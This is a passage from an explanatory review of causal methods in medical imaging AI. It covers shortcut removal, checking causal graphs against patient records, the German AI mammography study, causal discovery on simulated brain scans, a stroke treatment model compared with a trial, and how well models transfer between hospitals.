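The last four rows are feature-separation methods that differ in how they measure dependence between the two parts. On the reversed X-rays, ordinary training did worse than chance. Balancing recovered almost all of the lost performance, and the most elaborate methods did not beat it by more than the variation between runs. Their advantage was clearer on the retinal scans, where the covariate was artificial, and in the representation, which retained little information about sex. Balancing removes the training benefit of using sex as a clue, but the network can still encode it.

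Mutual information needed no balancing, but training on the X-rays took 52 minutes. Balancing alone took 2 minutes, and distance correlation with balancing, which Müller and Berens recommend as the best compromise, took 3.

Maximum mean discrepancy probably performed poorly because the formula in the paper only compares the distributions of values in the two parts of the representation. Two identical parts would receive no penalty, although they would be completely dependent. On the digits, with balancing added, the writing style could be predicted from the part meant for the digit 98% of the time.

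The benchmark's design is extreme, because a covariate that matches the label in 95% of cases is almost as good as the label itself. On the digits, no method improved much on ordinary training until the covariate matched the label in more than 85% of cases, though on the X-rays several methods already helped at 70–85%. Each representation also had only four numbers, two per part, far fewer than a clinical model would use.

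In both studies, balancing performed nearly as well as the best alternatives, which were the feature-separation methods on the X-rays and the control method on the brain scans. The control method has the advantage of handling continuous covariates such as age, and several covariates at once, without dividing them into groups. The feature-separation methods are better suited to covariates that can be predicted almost perfectly from the image, such as sex on a chest X-ray, because the control method cannot identify the image's own effect in those cases. Nobody has yet compared the control and feature-separation methods on the same data.

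### Shortcuts that nobody has named

All these remedies require a list of covariates. In a widely used collection of COVID-19 X-rays, which Müller and Berens cite, almost all the positive images came from one source and the negative ones from other hospitals. Networks learned to use the left and right markers, the annotations and the image borders. If a developer removes one of these shortcuts, the network may use another.

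Radiologists generally can't identify the features that reveal a person's sex or race on a brain scan, so looking at the image is not enough to find shortcuts. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, compare three networks: the one under examination, one trained on the same task with data balanced by sex, and one trained to recognise sex. They divide the images into regions and rank the regions by their influence on each network's output. If the examined network's ranking resembles the sex network's more than the balanced network's ranking does, the examined network is probably using sex, and the regions responsible for the extra resemblance show where. On chest X-rays and brain MRI, the extra resemblance rose with the strength of the association they had built into the training data, and weakening the suspect regions at test time improved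 accuracy for the group where it was lowest. The method can find shortcuts that people can't see, but a developer still has to suspect the trait behind a shortcut and have it on record.

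## How a graph is drawn, checked and compared with trials

The features a model should use, ignore or erase depend on a causal graph that someone has drawn. If an arrow is wrong, the model may drop a confounder or keep a collider. Patient records can rule out some graphs, but many graphs fit the same records equally well.

### What records can show about a graph

The testable part of a graph is its missing arrows. If no arrow joins two variables, the d-separation rule implies that they are independent after conditioning on some set of the other variables (possibly none). If they are still associated after that conditioning, the graph is wrong somewhere.

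Take an exercise programme for cancer patients, their muscle mass on CT, and their survival in years. Suppose all relationships are linear, the correlation between programme and muscle is 0.6, and the correlation between muscle and survival is 0.5. None of these four graphs has an arrow between programme and survival:

| Graph | Implied correlation between programme and survival | Effect of the programme on survival | Role of muscle |
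|---|---|---|---|
| programme → muscle → survival | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.30 | Mediator |
| programme ← muscle → survival | 0.30 | None | Confounder |
| programme ← muscle ← survival | 0.30 | None | Neither |
| programme → muscle ← survival | 0 | None | Collider |

If the recorded correlation is 0.30, the last graph is wrong. The other three all imply that programme and survival are independent among patients with equal muscle mass, so no amount of data on these variables can distinguish them. Yet the programme prolongs life in the first graph, whereas in the second it has no effect on survival and stronger patients join more often.

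Survival cannot influence an earlier muscle measurement, which excludes the third graph. If the scan was taken before the programme, only the second graph remains. Ellison and Rhoma (2025), in *Directed acyclic graphs as conceptual and analytical tools*, describe the same situation in epidemiology, where two graphs can both fit the data even though a factor is a confounder in one and a mediator in the other.

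Hidden causes are harder to deal with. Suppose the scan does date from before the programme, but the correlation between programme and survival is 0.45. An arrow from programme to survival would explain this, and a regression would put the programme's effect at (0.45 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.23. But a hidden factor such as motivation, with a link of about 0.39 both to joining and to survival, would produce the same three correlations even if the programme had no effect. A graph for estimating a treatment effect always has an arrow from treatment to outcome, so there is no missing arrow between them to test, and an unseen common cause of the two can go unnoticed however many patients there are.

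A wrong graph can also pass because there are too few patients. With 34, as in the Shanghai osteosarcoma study, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be significant at the 5% level. With hundreds of thousands of patients, even trivial associations are significant and count against a graph that is good enough for its purpose. Ellison and Rhoma recommend these checks for finding the range of graphs that fit, but do not regard them as a formal test of whether a graph is correct.

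### Two ways of using a graph

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) used a causal graph to determine their analysis of Germany's breast screening programme in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. They compared reading with and without an AI tool in 461,818 women. Two radiologists read each examination, and each chose case by case whether to use the tool. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of them used it.

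The tool had already assessed every examination and marked some as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. Some radiologists read the tagged examinations with the AI tool and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a synchronised zoom. This moved cancers into the control group. The researchers learned of this from conversations with users during the study and had to change their analysis plan.

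They then drew a graph and gave a reason for each arrow, citing earlier research for most of them. Breast cancer risk rises with age, for example, radiologists differ in skill and in their attitude to AI, and the tag influences which software they use. The graph also has a place for unknown causes of breast cancer. Two backdoor paths matter most:

- AI use ← pair of radiologists → cancer detected
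- AI use ← tag ← cancer present → cancer detected

Nobody can adjust for whether cancer is present, because screening misses some cancers. But the tag lies in the middle of the second path, so adjusting for it blocks that path. Eisemann and colleagues call the tag a proxy for cancer, but it works better than most proxies because the radiologists acted on the tag itself. The same is true when doctors judge emphysema by a sign on the scan. The argument assumes that radiologists chose their software before looking closely at the images. If a radiologist opened a case with the AI tool, saw something suspicious and submitted the report from the other viewer, a path through the image would stay open.

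The analysis estimated a propensity score from the pair of radiologists and the tag. It then used overlap weighting, which weights each examination by its probability of being in the other group (AI or control). Radiologists who nearly always or hardly ever used the tool therefore have little influence on the result. The raw detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After weighting, they were 6.7 and 5.7, a relative difference of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7–30.8%). The adjustment moved the estimate in the direction expected from the graph.

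Eisemann and colleagues checked their graph against the data, which were consistent with all 12 independences it implied. The estimate stayed at 17.6% when they also adjusted for age, breast density, screening round and the presence of a supervising radiologist. They then ran a placebo analysis, which kept the radiologists' habits but replaced the tool with an intervention that does nothing. The difference was 0.8%, which they take as a sign that no confounding remains, but its interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of more than half the estimated effect is still possible.

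The randomised trial MASAI had found a similar increase in detection, 20% (interval 0–50%), although it used AI differently, to decide whether one or two radiologists should read an examination. The two studies' results were less similar for recall. The share of women called back for more tests rose from 2.0% to 2.2% in MASAI and did not change significantly in Germany.

Other researchers draw a graph after they have finished the model. Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, studied 254 patients at one Chinese hospital who had a bleed deep in the brain and did not have surgery. After three months, 56 were severely disabled or dead. Statistical tests and a lasso reduced 1,215 candidate features to 14, eight of them measurements of texture in the CT image. Luo and colleagues then drew a graph with arrows from age and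 body mass index to the texture of the bleed, and from texture to the outcome. They call these pathways hypothesis-generating and say that the pathways do not establish causes.

Researchers can choose predictors by association, without a graph, if the model only forecasts outcomes under usual care. This becomes a problem when they use the model to reason about causes. Luo and colleagues changed a borderline patient's texture values, saw the predicted risk change greatly, and took this as support for the idea that uneven density in the bleed carries prognostic information of its own. But the change in risk shows only that the model relies on those values.

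Ellison and Rhoma worry that graphs could become a form of "virtue signaling" if reviewers treat including one as evidence of a careful analysis. Large graphs are also hard to check by eye. In a review of 144 published graphs, the reviewers made mistakes counting the variables and arrows in 39% of them. Ellison and Rhoma propose that a graph of a real process should include every variable needed to describe it, even those that nobody measured. The German graph comes much closer to this than most, because it includes unknown causes of cancer and treats the presence of cancer as unobserved.

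### Learning a graph from images

Missing arrows have detectable effects on data, so a program can search for a graph that fits them. This is called causal discovery. Nobody knows the true graph behind real brain scans, so Libert-Scott, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI*, made artificial scans using a graph they chose. They created simulated people by deforming a standard MRI scan, basing the deformations on the variation among 50 real brains. They then made chosen regions grow or shrink according to one invented variable, A, which could stand for age, or two, A and B.

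They tested five discovery methods on 1,000 simulated people for each of three graphs. The methods cannot read images, so software first measured the volumes of 32 brain regions. Libert-Scott and colleagues also told the methods that no region influences another, which made the task easier. Their published error rates correspond to these numbers of true and false arrows:

| Method | A → one region (1 true arrow) | A → two regions (2 true arrows) | A and B → one region (2 true arrows) |
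|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 1 true, 10 false | 2 true, 9 false | 2 true, 15 false |
| GES | 1 true, 5 false | 2 true, 9 false | 2 true, 14 false |
| LiNGAM | 1 true, 2 false | 1 true, 1 false | 1 true, 8 false |
| NOTEARS | 1 true, 1 false | 2 true, 1 false | 1 true, 1 false |
| DAGMA | 1 true, 1 false | 2 true, 2 false | 1 true, 1 false |

PC starts with every possible arrow and removes those that independence tests contradict, while GES searches for the graph with the best score. Both found all the true arrows but also many false ones. NOTEARS and DAGMA, which give each arrow a continuous weight, produced far fewer false arrows but missed one of the two causes in the last case.

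Libert-Scott and colleagues attribute the false arrows mainly to all brain regions sharing one skull. If one region grows, others must shrink, so their volumes are correlated even where no cause links them. In the first graph, NOTEARS and DAGMA each drew one false arrow, which pointed to a direct neighbour of the enlarged region and had the opposite sign, so it reflected real compression. PC, GES and LiNGAM also drew arrows to regions in the other half of the brain. Real scans would be even harder to analyse, because they could involve hidden causes and differences between scanners.

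Discovery methods have also performed poorly on ordinary tables of data. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested three of them on prediction tasks from health, employment and other fields. PC found any direct causes of the outcome in only 4 of 14 tasks, and the other two methods did so in 1 of 14 and 1 of 6. In one task, PC listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when the influence runs the other way. These methods can suggest arrows for experts to consider but cannot yet replace expert judgment.

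### A stroke model compared with a randomised trial

Comparison with a randomised trial can check the graph, the data and the fitted model together. *Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects in Acute Ischemic Stroke with Causal Transformation Models* (Herzog, Dürr and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for strokes in which a clot blocks blood flow to the brain. The treatment is thrombectomy, in which doctors remove the clot mechanically. The outcome is a disability score three months later, from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), and a score of 2 or less counts as good.

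The records came from 1,803 patients at five European centres. Herzog and colleagues kept the 1,275 with a stroke severity score of at least 6 on admission, to make the group more like the trial's patients, who had more severe strokes. Of these, 995 had thrombectomy. Their strokes were more severe than those of the others (median score 15 against 10), which is an example of confounding by indication.

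The graph came from expert knowledge. In it, the direct causes of the outcome are treatment, age, disability before the stroke and severity on admission. The experts disagreed about the arrow from earlier disability to severity, but included it because an independence test showed that the data did not fit a graph without it. The test cannot rule out a hidden common cause of the two, such as another illness, but this hardly matters for the treatment effect because the model conditions on both factors either way. An unrecorded factor that affects both treatment and outcome would matter, but the test could not have found one.

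Herzog and colleagues fitted one equation to each variable, given its causes in the graph. They then took the 500 patients of the MR CLEAN trial, which had randomised 233 to thrombectomy with usual care and 267 to usual care alone, and predicted each patient's outcome under both options. The shares of good outcomes were:

| | Usual care | Thrombectomy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 38.3% | 49.1% | 10.8 points |
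| MR CLEAN (95% interval) | 19.1% (14.6–24.4) | 32.6% (26.7–39.0) | 13.5 points (5.1–21.9) |

The predicted benefit is well inside the trial's interval, but the interval is so wide that this is weak evidence for the adjustment. The raw difference among the 1,275 patients in the records, 47.6% − 39.6% = 8.0 points, is also inside it. The analysis of all 1,803 patients is better evidence. In that analysis, the raw comparison makes thrombectomy look harmful (52.6% good outcomes with thrombectomy against 60.7% without it), whereas the model's estimate is below 10.8 points but still inside the trial's interval.

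The predicted outcomes themselves are much too good. The figure for usual care is twice the trial's, though Herzog and colleagues call the predictions slightly over-optimistic. They suggest the cause is the difference in age and severity between the two groups of patients. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model used the trial patients' own ages and severity scores. Doctors use thrombectomy mainly for clots in large arteries, which they find on a scan, and the model has no input for where the clot is. Many of the patients in the records who did not have thrombectomy probably had smaller blockages, and so recovered better than the trial's control patients. Care may also have improved since the trial's results appeared in 2015.

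The error in the predicted outcomes also makes the predicted benefit look more accurate than it is. By the figures in the table, the model predicts that thrombectomy multiplies the odds of a good outcome by about 1.55, compared with 2.05 in the trial. Applying the model's factor to the trial's true rate of 19.1% gives a benefit of about 8 points instead of 11, which is still inside the interval.

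The study aimed to identify the patients who benefit most from thrombectomy, but its model assumes that the treatment multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. Hoogland and colleagues recommend this simplification for datasets of this size. Under this assumption every predicted benefit is positive, so the model cannot identify patients who would not benefit.

Herzog and colleagues also sorted the trial's thrombectomy patients into five groups by their predicted chance of a good outcome, and the groups with better predictions had better outcomes. This tests prognosis. Testing predicted benefit would mean sorting all 500 patients by it and comparing the trial's two arms within each group. With about 100 patients per group, the standard error of each difference would be about 9 percentage points, so only large variations in benefit would be detectable.

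The study is evidence that a graph drawn by experts can bring an estimate from routine records close to a trial's result. All of the model's inputs are clinical, so the study does not test any image-derived factor.

### Do causal predictors transfer better between hospitals?

Another advantage some researchers expect from causal graphs is that a model restricted to causes of the outcome will keep working in a new hospital. This property is usually called *transportability*, which *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* defines as a model's ability to keep its performance in a population separate from the one it was developed on.

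*Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* gives the theoretical argument for diagnostic models. Suppose scans show shrinkage of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, in 80% of people with cognitive impairment and 20% of people without it. In a memory clinic where half the patients are impaired, someone with this sign has an 80% chance of impairment. In a population where only 10% are impaired, the chance is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 31%, but a model trained in the clinic would still predict 80%. Its AUC would not change, because the sign separates the two groups equally well in both settings, but its calibration would be poor. A cause of the disease does not have this problem. If a gene variant raises a person's risk from 5% to 15%, it does so whether the variant is common or rare, as long as the other causes stay the same.

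In *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023) drew a causal graph from the literature and tested the independences it implied on the records of 1,737 older people in the US and Canada. After seeing the results they added 13 arrows, but some violations remained that they could not explain. In the final graph, age, education, the APOE ε4 gene variant and the proteins tau and amyloid are among the causes of cognitive impairment, and the volumes of the hippocampus and the ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain) are consequences of it.

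Equations fitted to the graph were used to simulate training data and four new populations. Two of these were younger, one had fewer carriers of the gene variant, and in one a different mechanism determined tau. The models differed most clearly in the population with an average age of 35 instead of 73. There, the average gap between predicted and actual risk grew by 0.9 percentage points for a logistic regression that used only causes, 3.1 points for one that used every predictor, and 30 points for one that used only consequences. In the population with fewer carriers, the models that used only causes and only consequences differed by only 0.8 points. The models that used every predictor had the highest AUC in every population.

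This confirms the theory more than it tests it, because the simulated populations came from the same graph that defined the causes. Some of the equations were also doubtful. They made impairment slightly less likely with age, so a population with an average age of 35 still had an impairment rate of 68%. The graph also lists the volume inside the skull as a consequence of impairment, although that volume hardly changes in adult life.

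Nastl and Hardt tested the idea on real data from 16 prediction tasks, such as diabetes, hospital mortality and income. They trained models in some settings and tested them in others. For each task they chose a set of features that almost certainly influence the outcome, and a wider set that arguably do. In all 16 tasks, models with all available features were more accurate than models with either causal set, in both the original and new settings. Five tasks had features caused by the outcome, and adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new setting.

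However, the causal sets were small. For hospital mortality, the strict set had 5 of the 7,491 features. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models with strictly causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory, which guarantees the best worst-case result when the features can shift by any amount and the model includes every direct cause of the outcome, but they doubt that real tabular data meet these conditions.

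Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that many of the supposedly causal features in these data were among the least stable. In the income task, for example, the link between income and place of birth or race changed a lot between settings, which suggests unmeasured common causes or a wrong choice of causal features. Many of the non-causal features hardly changed, so using them improved the model.

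They also ran a simulation that shows when each side is right. With one non-causal feature r instead of several, their equation is

y = ax + s·br + noise

where x is a cause of the outcome y, and s is 1 in the training data. If x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1, a model that uses both features has an average squared error of 1 + (1 − s)²b² in the new setting, and a model that uses only x has an error of 1 + s²b². If nothing changes (s = 1), the first model is better. If the non-causal link reverses (s = −1), its error is 1 + 4b² against 1 + b², and the causal model is better. The two are equal at s = ½, so dropping the non-causal feature pays only if its link with the outcome loses more than half its strength.

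Differences in study design explain much of the disagreement between the two sets of results. Fehr and colleagues imposed large shifts and measured calibration, which suffers when a disease becomes rarer. Nastl and Hardt measured accuracy under the milder shifts found in real data, with many of the causes missing. The studies agree where they measured something similar, since the models with every predictor also had the best AUC in the simulated populations. *Adaptive-CaRe* (2026) addresses the same trade-off. Because a purely causal model can lose informative biomarkers, it keeps all the features and penalises a model for relying on any feature more than that feature's estimated causal contribution justifies.

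The most direct evidence about hospitals comes from *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026), which uses both clinical and CT predictors. Its method limits the weights a model can give to its predictors, partly by using published ranges. The researchers trained a model at each of 33 hospitals in a US lung screening trial and tested it at the other 32. The method did better than eight others in all 264 comparisons. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious, was between 0.80 and 1.25 for 28 of the 33 models, compared with 8 of 33 without the limits. However, the published ranges add information from other studies to a model trained at a single hospital, so some of the gain may come from having more information and not from that information being causal.

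None of these studies estimated a treatment effect, so Nastl and Hardt's result does not justify including mediators or colliders in a model that guides treatment. Changes in treatment can also cause the kind of large shift that favours causal methods. Nastl and Hardt say that such methods may help predict pneumonia deaths outside hospital, as in the asthma case.

In diagnosis from images, using only causes would usually mean discarding the scan, because most of what it shows is a consequence of the disease. If the disease looks the same in the new hospital and is only rarer there, it is better to keep the scan and correct the prediction for the lower prevalence. In the hippocampus example, the clinic's prediction of 80% corresponds to odds of 4. Multiplying by the new odds of impairment, 0.1/0.9, and dividing by the old, 0.5/0.5, gives odds of 0.44, or a 31% chance of impairment, which is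 correct for the new population.
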